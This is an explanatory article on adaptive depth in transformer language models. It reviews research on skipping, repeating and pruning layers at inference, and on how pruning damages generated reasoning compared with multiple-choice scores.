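# Skipping and repeating transformer layers at inference: what layer redundancy shows about adaptive depth

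## How a transformer's depth can be changed after training

A transformer is a neural network built as a stack of layers, and nearly every current language model is one. Mid-sized models have a few dozen layers. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with between 28 and 60. Normally, all text passes through every layer once, in the same order as in training, so an easy question takes as much computation per token as a hard one. Adaptive depth means that the input determines which layers run and how often.

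Interest in changing a transformer's depth after training grew because trained transformers tolerate a surprising amount of tampering. Researchers have deleted layers or run some of them twice, often with little loss of accuracy and sometimes with a gain. Further steps are needed to get from these results to the conclusion that each question may have its own best depth, which a clever enough program could find. Following those steps requires knowing what a layer does.

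### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The layers then revise these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

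In symbols, with h(l) for the stream that enters layer l and f_l for what the layer adds:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

For a text of T tokens and vectors of width d, h(l) and f_l(h(l)) are both tables of T rows and d columns. Every layer's input and output have this shape, so if a layer is skipped or repeated, the next layer still receives a table it can process. Skipping layer s means setting h(s+1) equal to h(s), as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) write it in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* Repeating a layer means feeding its output back in as its input.

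The additive form also means that skipping layer s changes the stream only slightly at that point if the layer adds little to a large running total. But the layers are not independent, so removing f_3 changes the inputs of layers 4, 5 and so on, and therefore what they add. The computation will still run because the shapes match, but the answer may be wrong.

Normalisation matters here too. Layer normalisation takes a vector v, subtracts the mean μ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and shift: γ(v − μ)/σ + β. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared two places to put it. The original transformer normalises the stream itself after every addition (post-norm). The later variant, pre-norm, normalises only the copy that goes into each part of the layer, and leaves the stream alone until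 one last normalisation before the prediction. The Llama and Qwen models that Csordás and colleagues studied are all pre-norm, and one of their layers runs like this:

- a = Attention(Norm(h(l)))
- ĥ = h(l) + a
- m = FeedForward(Norm(ĥ))
- h(l+1) = ĥ + m

So f_l(h(l)) is a + m. In a pre-norm model, the last vector is the first vector plus every layer's update, so skipping a layer removes one term from the sum. In a post-norm model, each normalisation also rescales the sum so far. Pre-norm also helps with repeated layers, because an extra run may make the stream larger than it ever was in training, and the next normalisation removes that excess size from the layer's input. Normalisation does not correct the stream's direction, so a program can still give a layer an input unlike any in its training.

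### The key-value cache

Models generate text one token at a time. In the attention part of each layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and mixes their values according to how well the keys match. Earlier tokens' keys and values don't change between steps, so the model stores them separately for each layer in the key-value cache.

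If token 5 skips layer 3 and token 6 runs it, token 6 needs the layer-3 keys and values of all five earlier tokens, but the cache holds only four. *SafeDepth* (2026), which proposes a method that decides for each token whether to skip a layer, identifies this missing cache entry as one of two problems with skipping. The other is that the next layer receives unfamiliar input.

Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, sort the existing remedies for tokens that stop early into four:

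- run the missing layers after all when a later token needs them, which gives back much of the saving;
- forbid any token to go deeper than the token before it, so that the gap never arises;
- copy the token's last state into all the layers it missed and compute keys and values from that;
- hide the token from later tokens at those layers.

In tests on a Llama model with one billion parameters, each remedy reduced speed, accuracy or the freedom to stop early. Other methods avoid the problem of missing keys and values. *FFN-SkipLLM* (2024) skips only feed-forward parts, which have no keys or values, and *SafeDepth* still computes a skipped layer's keys and values but omits the rest. The best way to fill in missing entries seems to depend on the network. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) studies models that run the same layers repeatedly. Copying the hidden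 state was the policy that failed in those models, whereas earlier work on an ordinary stack had found it harmless and had found copying the keys and values damaging.

The cache has no missing keys or values when all tokens, in both the question and the answer, follow the same sequence of layers. Repeating a layer then requires only some extra bookkeeping, because a layer that runs twice produces two sets of keys and values. Štefánik and colleagues give each step of the sequence its own slot in the cache, so a layer's second run on a new token uses the keys and values from its second run on earlier tokens.

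### Programs

Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, proposed treating the layers of a pretrained model as modules that one can leave out, repeat or stack in any order, with a separate "chain-of-layers" for each input. A sequel with almost the same title, Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, calls such a sequence a program and writes it as a list of layer numbers. Numbering starts at 0, so a six-layer model has layers 0 to 5:

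| Program | Layers in order of running | Layer runs | Distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pass | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Skip layer 3 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Repeat the block 2–3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Skip layer 4, repeat layer 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 6 | 5 |

The phrase "fewer layers" can be misleading. The program in the last row leaves out a layer but takes exactly as much computing time as the standard pass, because computing time depends on the total number of layer runs. The number of distinct layers only measures how much of the model is used.

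The number of possible programs grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer can be skipped, run once or run twice, six layers allow 3⁶ = 729 programs, and 28 layers allow about 23 trillion. Searches therefore cover only some of them. In their 2026 search, Li and colleagues skip or repeat only blocks of at most four layers, with at most four repetitions. Štefánik and colleagues allow blocks of four layers with at most two extra passes.

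### How often the choice is made, and on what kind of model

A scheme can choose one program for all inputs, one for each input, or one for each token. The first is static removal, in which a deleted layer stays deleted for every input. In the second, all of an input's tokens follow the same program. Only the third leaves gaps in the cache. Some schemes fall in between, such as that of Štefánik and colleagues, who fit one program to a whole task from a handful of solved examples. Finer choices have more potential, because a program shared by a whole answer has to be deep enough for its most demanding token, but they also require many more decisions, each of which can go wrong. Only schemes that choose per input or per token count as adaptive depth.

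How to interpret a result depends just as much on how the model was trained. A frozen model keeps its original weights, which were trained only on the standard pass. Researchers may train a small router to choose which layers to run, but this doesn't change the layers. Other models are trained for variable depth, either by skipping layers at random (layer dropout) or by running one shared block a varying number of times. A frozen model that still works without a layer shows that ordinary training can produce this tolerance, while the same result in a model trained with layer dropout shows that the dropout training worked. Some methods fall in between and retrain the model briefly after removing layers or, like *SafeDepth*, replace the skipped layer with a small trained adapter.

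### Ranking answers and producing them

Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, which can be marked without the model writing anything. In likelihood scoring, the tester computes the probability that the model assigns to each option and counts the question as correct if the right option scores highest. For an option of several tokens, the score is the sum of the log-probabilities, often divided by length. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with generative benchmarks, on which the model has to produce a sequence of tokens that arrives at a valid solution.

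Likelihood scoring is much more forgiving than text generation. Suppose a model with missing layers gives the right option a probability of 0.02, each of three wrong options 0.01, and the remaining 0.95 to tokens that make no sense there. The model is marked correct because the right option ranks highest, but if asked to write, it will almost certainly produce nonsense. Errors also accumulate over longer outputs. If a model gets each token right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors and no chance to recover, it will complete a 100-token solution without an error only 37 per cent of the time.

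The scoring method can affect which layers a study finds important. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from two 8-billion-parameter models and tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter much under likelihood scoring, but the middle and deep layers did too when the models had to generate their answers.

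Scores on generated answers can also depend on whether the model may reason first. Štefánik and colleagues start the model's reply with the words "The final answer is", so that it must answer without writing out any reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B gets 49.7 per cent of their MMLU questions right this way and 62.9 per cent when it may reason first. A program that beats the standard pass when reasoning is prevented may therefore not beat the model as people normally use it.

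### Pass@k and oracles

A method may propose several programs for a question. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. In the 2026 paper by Li and colleagues, the attempts are the k programs their predictor ranks highest, and for the ordinary model they are k randomly sampled answers. A user could get the pass@1 accuracy in practice, but could get the pass@5 accuracy only with a way to tell which of the five answers is right, as a programmer with a good set of tests might have.

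An oracle is any choice of program made with knowledge of the right answer. Examples are pass@5 and a search that tries hundreds of programs on a question and keeps those whose output matches the answer key. These can include rescuing programs, which get a question right that the standard pass gets wrong. Oracles are useful as upper bounds on rules that work without the answer. Štefánik and colleagues call the gap between an oracle and the best such rule "the price of selection".

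The bound can be very loose, though. If ten programs guess at random among four options, at least one will be correct on 94 per cent of questions. Štefánik and colleagues therefore also report a stricter oracle, which samples each program's answer twice and counts the program only if both answers are right. This removes much of the luck but not all of it, since the ten random programs would still score 48 per cent, compared with an accuracy of 25 per cent for any one of them.

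### Four claims

Results on layer redundancy can support any of four claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

1. Layers can be spared on average: a model with fewer layer runs scores about as well over a whole test set.
2. Different inputs are served by different layers: a program that suits one question fails on another, and the difference is repeatable.
3. A rule can choose the layers without knowing the answer.
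4. That rule carries over to tasks it was not fitted to.

An example with ten questions and two six-layer models, A and B, shows how much the first two differ. On the standard pass, both models answer questions 1 to 8 correctly. Without layer 3, model A again answers questions 1 to 8 correctly, while model B answers questions 3 to 10. Both models therefore have the same average results, with eight correct answers whether or not they skip layer 3, and skipping it saves each a sixth of its layer runs. An oracle that chose whether to skip layer 3 for each question would get all ten right with model B but still only eight with model A. Model A thus gains nothing from adaptive depth, and it makes sense to delete its layer 3 permanently.

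Getting those two extra answers from model B would require a rule that uses the question alone to decide whether to skip layer 3, skipping it for 9 and 10 and keeping it for 1 and 2. If the ten questions are all arithmetic, the rule may depend on features that don't help with questions about law. Before building the rule, it would be worth running questions 9 and 10 again, reworded or freshly sampled, to see whether skipping the layer still corrects the answers.

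## Removing the same layers for every input

Static removal is the simplest test of whether a trained model needs all its layers. The experimenter deletes some layers permanently, runs the shorter model on a test set and compares its score with the original's. A layer is redundant if the model tolerates its removal. More exactly, for a measure M on which higher is better, a set of layers R is redundant within a tolerance ε if

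M(full model) − M(model without R) ≤ ε

Layers that are redundant by one measure can be indispensable by another, and training the model further after removing them can also change whether they count as redundant.

Removing layers can leave a model's benchmark score almost unchanged while severely damaging its next-token predictions. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed nine of the 32 layers from a version of Llama-2-7B whose weights were stored at reduced precision. The model's MMLU score went from 43.17 to 43.35 per cent, but its perplexity rose from 8.03 to 40.78. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so the model went from being about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens to being as uncertain as if it were choosing among 41.

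### Choosing which layers to remove

Layer dropping is older than today's language models. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) write that Hassan Sajjad and colleagues tried it on BERT-style models, which have a few hundred million parameters and fill in masked words instead of continuing a text. Dropping the final layers worked best there too, but the shallow layers were the most similar to each other, whereas Gromov and colleagues found that the deeper layers were the most similar in larger models.

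The direct way to rank layers is to remove each one and measure how much worse the model performs. *BUDDY* (2026) describes two methods that do this. Shortened LLaMA records how much perplexity rises when each layer is missing, then removes the layers with the smallest rises. SLEB removes one layer at a time and measures again after each removal. This takes longer, but it accounts for the possibility that the model may work without either of two layers but not without both.

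ShortGPT uses a cheaper rule, which needs only one run of the intact model over some sample text. Its score for a layer, Block Influence, compares the direction of the residual stream before and after the layer:

BI(l) = 1 − average over tokens t of [ h(l)_t · h(l+1)_t / (‖h(l)_t‖ ‖h(l+1)_t‖) ]

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the layer leaves the direction unchanged, the cosine is 1 and BI is 0. Men and colleagues computed BI on PG19, a collection of books, and deleted the layers with the lowest scores, without retraining. They removed about a quarter of each model's parameters:

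| Model | Parameters removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1% | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.6% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2% | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 20.8 → 0.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7% | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage from four options, while in XSum it writes a summary. Removing layers almost completely destroyed both 7-billion-parameter models' ability to summarise, but lowered Llama-2-7B's exam score by less than two points. Men and colleagues suspected that errors accumulate as a model writes its answer and that larger models withstand this better.

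The main reported result is that the pruned models keep roughly 90 per cent of the original performance, averaged over 13 benchmarks. Such percentages overstate how much ability a pruned model keeps, because guessing also earns points. On MMLU, which has four options per question, a model that guessed at random would score 25 per cent, which is 55 per cent of Llama-2-7B's score.

### Cutting out a block and repairing the join

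Gromov and colleagues remove a block of adjacent layers instead of scattered ones. A single block leaves only one place where a layer receives unfamiliar input, however many layers the block contains, whereas scattered removals leave several. To find a block that the stream passes through almost unchanged, they use the angular distance between the input of layer l and the input of layer l + n:

d(l, n) = (1/π) · arccos[ h(l)_T · h(l+n)_T / (‖h(l)_T‖ ‖h(l+n)_T‖) ]

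Here T is the last token of the text, the only one whose vector can depend on all the others. The distance is 0 for the same direction and 0.5 for a right angle. It contains the same cosine as BI: a cosine of 0.95 gives a BI of 0.05 and an angular distance of 0.10. The procedure is then:

1. Pick the number of layers to remove, n.
2. Run sample texts through the full model and average d(l, n) for every possible starting layer l.
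3. Take the starting layer l* with the smallest average distance.
4. Delete layers l* to l* + n − 1, so that the old input of layer l* goes straight into layer l* + n.
5. Optionally, "heal" the model with light fine-tuning.

The healing step used QLoRA, which stores the original weights at 4-bit precision and trains only small added matrices. Each model was trained on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4, a large collection of web text, and each experiment ran on a single GPU.

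They tried this on seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. On each model, MMLU accuracy stayed roughly level as they removed more layers, then dropped suddenly to chance. The drop came with 45 to 55 per cent of layers removed for the Llama-2 models, about 35 per cent for Mistral-7B, 25 per cent for Phi-2 and 20 per cent for the Qwen models. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, followed the same pattern. Healing moved the threshold only slightly.

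Healing mattered much more for a cruder rule that needs no measurement and simply deletes the n layers just before the last one. Accuracy under this rule quickly fell towards guessing without healing, but healing brought it nearly level with the search for the most similar block. Gromov and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuning repairs the join between the remaining layers and does not teach the model anything new. That seems right, given how little training it took. However, their strongest results depend on this fine-tuning and don't describe a frozen model, so a program that skipped the same layers at inference would get the unhealed scores.

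### When exam scores and next-token loss diverge

The same experiments measured next-token loss on C4 text not used for healing. Before healing, the loss jumped at about the point where exam scores dropped. After healing, it rose slowly and roughly in proportion to the number of layers removed, with no visible jump at that point. For Llama-2-70B, the loss rose gradually up to at least 80 per cent removal, although MMLU scores had fallen to chance somewhere between 40 and 50 per cent.

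Below the threshold, the loss can worsen while accuracy stays the same. If the probability of the right option falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and no other option exceeds 0.3, the loss on that token rises from 0.51 to 0.92, but the answer is still right. Above the threshold, a healed model can predict ordinary web text fairly well and still be useless at exam questions. Gromov and colleagues left open why healing removes the jump in loss but not the sudden drop in accuracy.

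They also looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as soon as the loss starts to rise. Llama-2-70B's accuracy on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, began to drop when the first layers were removed. On a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, accuracy again stayed level for a while. They took this as initial evidence that deep layers matter for reasoning, and that long answers alone do not cause the early drop.

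The second half of that conclusion rests on a weak test. The unpruned model scored about 43 per cent on MMLU when it wrote out its reasoning and about 69 per cent when it didn't, so the written reasoning wasn't helping, and damaging it might barely lower the score. HellaSwag is more informative because it is also multiple-choice, yet performance on it fell from the start of pruning. The answer format alone therefore can't explain why pruning lowers performance on some tasks more than others.

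Removing even a few layers can do damage that doesn't show up in MMLU scores. *Dr.LLM* (2025) reprints results for ShortGPT and FlexiDepth, two methods that each save four layers in Llama-3-8B. FlexiDepth does this by training a router to skip layers. The two methods score almost the same on MMLU, at 66.4 and 66.3 per cent, but on GSM8K ShortGPT gets 53.6 per cent and FlexiDepth 65.7. On HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, ShortGPT scores 9.2 and FlexiDepth 32.3. FlexiDepth had the benefit of training on 326,000 examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of layers.

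### Attention and feed-forward parts

Pruning can also remove only the attention part or only the feed-forward part of a layer. Men and colleagues tried this on the last layer of Llama-2-7B, measuring perplexity on 100 samples from PG19. The intact model had a perplexity of 7.60. Removing the whole last layer raised it to 13.37, removing only the feed-forward part raised it to 12.35, and removing only the attention part raised it to 7.65. Nearly all of the damage therefore came from losing the feed-forward part. They suggest that this part effectively belongs to the step that turns the stream into token probabilities, which would also explain why pruning rules do better when they spare the last layer.

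This evidence comes only from the last layer of one model, where attention may have little left to retrieve from other tokens. Attention elsewhere could be much more important. Where a layer's attention is dispensable, removing it shrinks the cache, because that layer no longer needs to store keys and values.

### Whether the deepest layers matter least

Gromov and colleagues found the deep layers easiest to remove, and Men and colleagues found most of the redundancy in the middle and later layers. By contrast, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, concluded that the shallower layers are more redundant. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which each have 80 layers, and measured the rise in perplexity on C4. The first few layers were critical, and removing the first raised perplexity above 10,000. Beyond those, removing deeper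 layers raised perplexity more. They saw the same pattern in a pre-norm model they had trained themselves.

Most of this conflict comes from what each study measured and whether it repaired the model. Chen and Wei measured perplexity and did no repair. In the closest matching condition of Gromov and colleagues, which deleted layers from the deep end without repair, the C4 loss also rose very rapidly, even for small cuts. Those deletions seemed to do little harm only after repair. The choice of measure also mattered in ShortGPT's experiments, where deleting the deepest layers first looked like a good rule when judged by MMLU but a relatively poor one when judged by perplexity. A late layer may sharpen the probabilities of thousands of tokens without changing which of MMLU's four answer letters ranks first.

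Similarity scores can mislead because they measure how far a layer turns the stream, not how much the output depends on that turn. Men and colleagues show why deep layers in pre-norm models get low scores. At the start of training, the length of the stream grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers passed, while the size of each layer's update stays about the same. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. If the stream has length 2, the cosine is 2/√5 and BI is 0.106. If it has length 7, the cosine is 7/√50 and BI is 0.010. The same-sized update gets about a tenth of the score because it comes later, when the stream is longer. It can still matter if it points in a direction that the final prediction is sensitive to.

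The word "shallow" also refers to different layers in the two arguments. When Gromov and colleagues deleted shallow layers from Llama-2-7B, MMLU accuracy fell more than when they chose layers by their similarity rule. Chen and Wei's claim that shallow layers can be removed with little loss excludes the first few, which they also found indispensable.

Some results still disagree. In the smaller models that Men and colleagues tested, removing a single layer with a low BI score tended to raise perplexity less than removing one with a high score. In the two 70-billion-class models, removing a layer did more harm the deeper the layer was. The models differ in size, generation and training, and no experiment has yet separated these causes, so it is unsafe to assume that a ranking of layers from one model family holds for another.

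### Damage to generated reasoning

Later studies concentrated on tasks that require written output, where ShortGPT's summaries and Gromov and colleagues' maths scores had shown pruned models to be weak. Shrestha and colleagues removed about 25 per cent of the layers from several models and then tried to restore their performance, mainly by fine-tuning each pruned model on the unpruned model's answers to a set of prompts. After this fine-tuning, a Llama-3.1-8B pruned by BI kept 91 per cent of its original performance on seven multiple-choice benchmarks but only 62 per cent on four that require written output.

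They also gave the repair a more favourable test, by training all the weights on solutions to GSM8K's own training problems and then testing on GSM8K:

| Model | Layers removed | Unpruned | Pruned, before training | Best score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

The last column is the highest test-set score reached during training, so if anything it overstates performance. Mistral's training solutions contained many more errors than the other models', which may explain some of its poor recovery.

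These losses could still come from accumulated errors, as Men and colleagues suspected. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the answer is a single digit and errors cannot accumulate. Pruning reduced average accuracy over three model families from 72.5 to 29 per cent, and repair raised it only to 51.1. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 96 to 37 per cent and recovered to 74. Free-form answers were less accurate than single digits at every stage, so errors do accumulate, but pruning had also damaged the models' ability to do arithmetic. The repaired model also had trouble choosing the right closing bracket for a line of code.

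Shrestha and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the errors in 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the original Qwen and 100 from the repaired one. Pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23, while logic errors stayed level at 67 and 66. The team interprets this as a shift towards calculation errors. But these figures are shares of each model's wrong answers, and the repaired model solved only about a third as many problems as the original, so its total number of logic errors must have risen too.

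Heavier retraining might do better. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and retraining the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Even after further fine-tuning, it solved only 23.9 per cent of GSM8K problems. Its makers reported stronger results after additional training on maths, code and instructions, which the public version didn't receive, so the low score doesn't prove that the loss is permanent.

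Removing fewer layers does less harm but also gives a smaller speedup. With two layers removed, the models kept roughly 85 to 90 per cent of their performance and generated text 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast. Removing a quarter of the layers made them only about 1.3 times as fast. Removing layers one at a time showed that which layers are sensitive depends on the task. Summaries were mostly stable, but maths and coding scores dropped sharply when particular layers were removed, and those layers differed between models.

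### Long chains of thought

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and normally become more accurate when allowed to write more. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested whether this still holds after removing one to three layers. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, they gave the pruned Qwen3-8B budgets from 512 to 8,192 thinking tokens. Averaged over three pruning methods, accuracy with one layer missing rose from 35 to 45 per cent as the budget grew. With two of the model's 36 layers missing, it rose only from 8 to 15 per cent. MMLU scores, by contrast, declined only gradually as ShortGPT removed more layers.

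The pruned models often got stuck repeating themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least ten times. By this count, 10 per cent of the intact Qwen3-8B's answers looped, rising to 40 per cent after ShortGPT removed one layer and 100 per cent after it removed two. Fine-tuning on worked solutions nearly eliminated looping, but accuracy stayed well below the original, and the gap widened as the thinking budget grew. Penalising repeated tokens during generation made accuracy worse. The looping was evidently a symptom of damaged reasoning, which suppressing the repetition did not repair.

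Removing almost any single layer of s1.1-7B, another reasoning model, impaired its performance on AIME24. Hardly any of its layers are therefore redundant for long reasoning, even though models of its size can lose several layers and still score about as well on a multiple-choice exam.

The ranking can also depend on the sample text. On books, BI ranked layers 20, 17 and 21 of Qwen3-8B as the most dispensable, but on competition maths problems it ranked layers 2, 3 and 1 first. For Llama-3.1-8B the ranking barely changed, and it began with layers in the mid-twenties on both samples. The Qwen result hints that different inputs may rely on different layers, but a low BI on maths text shows only that a layer barely changes the direction of the residual stream there. The model might still need that layer to solve the problems.

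## What the spared layers were doing

A model can keep its exam scores after losing several layers but fail at long calculations. Whether adaptive depth can exploit this difference depends on why removing layers does so little damage on other tasks. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, and more than one could be true of the same model.

Under the refinement explanation, each layer slightly improves a single running prediction, so skipping a layer leaves that prediction slightly less refined. Adaptive depth would then mean stopping once further layers no longer change the answer.

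The ensemble explanation comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie argued in 2016 that a network with residual connections behaves like a collection of many shallow networks. With two layers, the final stream is

h(2) = h(0) + f_0(h(0)) + f_1(h(0) + f_0(h(0)))

With two layers, information can pass through both, either one alone, or neither, which makes four paths. With n layers there are 2ⁿ. Deleting a layer removes half of the paths and leaves the rest intact. If the paths give similar estimates with different errors, adding them up averages out the errors. The number of layers would then matter more than which layers run, so there would be little point in giving each question its own sequence of layers.

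The third explanation treats redundancy as a by-product of pre-norm training. *The Curse of Depth* (2025) made this argument, which *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises: the variance of the stream can grow exponentially with depth, until the derivative of a deep layer approaches the identity matrix. The derivative is

∂h(l+1)/∂h(l) = I + ∂f_l/∂h(l)

Because the layer normalises its input, the same change to a longer stream has less effect on f_l, so the second term shrinks. This matters even when growth is slower than exponential. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that, with the square-root growth Men and colleagues described, a layer that follows L others needs an update about √L times as long as theirs to overwrite the stream. On this account, better training might put the spare layers to use, and their redundancy today is little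 evidence of how much depth a question needs.

All three differ from the traditional view of depth as composition, in which early layers solve subproblems and later layers combine the results. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, point out that under composition, simple inputs should stop changing early while complex ones keep changing. They expect no such sharp stop under refinement or averaging. This is awkward for adaptive depth, because composition most clearly predicts a different depth for each input but also predicts the most damage from removing layers.

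### Deleting, swapping and copying layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then tested the models on a million tokens of text without retraining. The altered models generally kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original prediction accuracy, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers of the Pythia models. In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, so a middle layer still contributes something useful when it runs slightly out of order.

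From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference:

1. **Detokenization.** The earliest layers combine tokens that belong to the same word or name. Their attention concentrates on nearby tokens.
2. **Feature engineering.** Layers up to about the midpoint build features such as facts and sentiment but make little progress towards the next token.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** Later layers turn these features into candidate tokens. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85 per cent of the way through.
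4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last few layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it.

Evidence of averaging in the third stage comes from simple classifiers trained to predict from neuron activity whether a word would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used several neurons beat those that used any single one, and sometimes beat the model itself. The four stages overlap, though, and describe averages over many tokens. Particular kinds of token may be processed differently, and those differences are what matter for adaptive depth.

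In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made more drastic changes, mainly to a frozen Llama-2-7B. They left the first and last few layers alone and altered a growing number of layers in between. They measured performance as the median over five benchmarks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and the intact model scores 1.

| Change to the middle layers | Effect on the median score |
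|---|---|
| Run in parallel on the same input, average the results, and repeat three times | Among the two smallest losses |
| Run in random order | Among the two smallest losses |
| Run in reverse order | Larger loss than random order |
| Run in parallel once | Larger loss than reverse order |
| Skip | Larger loss than running in parallel |
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | By far the largest loss, quickly reaching chance |

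Replacing the middle layers with copies failed, which shows that these layers are not interchangeable. Sun and colleagues found that skipping layers largely preserved the full model's pattern of similarity between layers' states, whereas the copies pushed the residual stream steadily away from what later layers were trained to process. Replacing layers with copies is a harsher test than repeating a block in order, because it removes the original layers.

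Order mattered most for maths and abstract reasoning. When layers ran in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, where they dropped steeply. In one shopping problem, the parallel version set up the sums correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. Averaging may therefore be a better description of how the model completes an everyday sentence than of how it does arithmetic. Pythia-6.9B also tolerated reordering less well than Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B.

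### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, shows what a model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix W_U to an intermediate stream:

p(l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h(l)))

A later variant, the tuned lens, first passes h(l) through a small trained linear map with an offset, because middle layers may represent information differently from the last one. It estimates the model's final prediction, whereas the logit lens measures how close h(l) already is to a readable answer.

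Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the prediction at each layer of Llama-3.1-70B with the model's final prediction. From around the middle layer onward, the two predicted distributions moved closer together and their five most likely tokens overlapped much more.

Several other measurements changed at the same depth. The relative size of a layer's contribution, ‖a + m‖ / ‖h(l)‖, was fairly steady through the first half, then fell sharply, especially for attention, before rising again in the last few layers. Most layers before the midpoint partly erased what was in the residual stream, while later layers mostly strengthened it. These changes are consistent with the second half refining a prediction from information already present. But a small update can still be important, so Csordás and colleagues also intervened on the layers directly.

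### How much later layers build on earlier ones

Their intervention runs the same prompt twice. The first run records the stream h(l) at every layer. The second skips layer s and records the altered stream h̄(l). For each later layer l, they then calculate how much its update has changed:

E(s, l) = ‖[h(l+1) − h(l)] − [h̄(l+1) − h̄(l)]‖ / ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖

A value of 0 means that layer l adds exactly what it added before, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the original update. The value is the maximum over tokens and prompts, so a dependency that affects only a few tokens still shows up.

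Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. But skipping a late layer changed the model's output probabilities for the current token about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers therefore do necessary work on the current prediction, but mostly independently of one another.

To isolate the effect on future tokens, they skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured the changes at later positions. The skip could then affect later tokens only through attention. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely changed the later tokens' computations, except for a few layers at the very top, and changed their predictions relatively little. Most of what a late layer computes is therefore used to predict the immediate next token.

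These results mostly rest on ten GSM8K problems. The pattern also appeared in Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters, and instruction tuning didn't remove it. Qwen3-32B, however, used all its layers. Its early layers seemed to collect information separately until about layer 40, where the model began to combine information across tokens. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the skip test to models of protein sequences and again found that late layers usually had weak effects on later computation, although the separation was less sharp in ESM3.

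### Whether harder problems use more layers

If models solved problems step by step across their layers, problems with more steps should depend on later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e_l:

D = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

Here e_l is the average effect of skipping layer l on later layers' computations at future tokens. The test used 20 questions for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, whose questions require chaining facts together. The score did not rise with difficulty or the number of steps.

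They also replaced one token's vector at a chosen layer with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model, including those needed only for the later steps. A model working through the sum in order would have needed those tokens for longer.

Twenty questions per level may be too few to detect a modest trend. The depth score counts only effects on future tokens, so it would also miss any extra work the late layers did on the current token when a question was hard.

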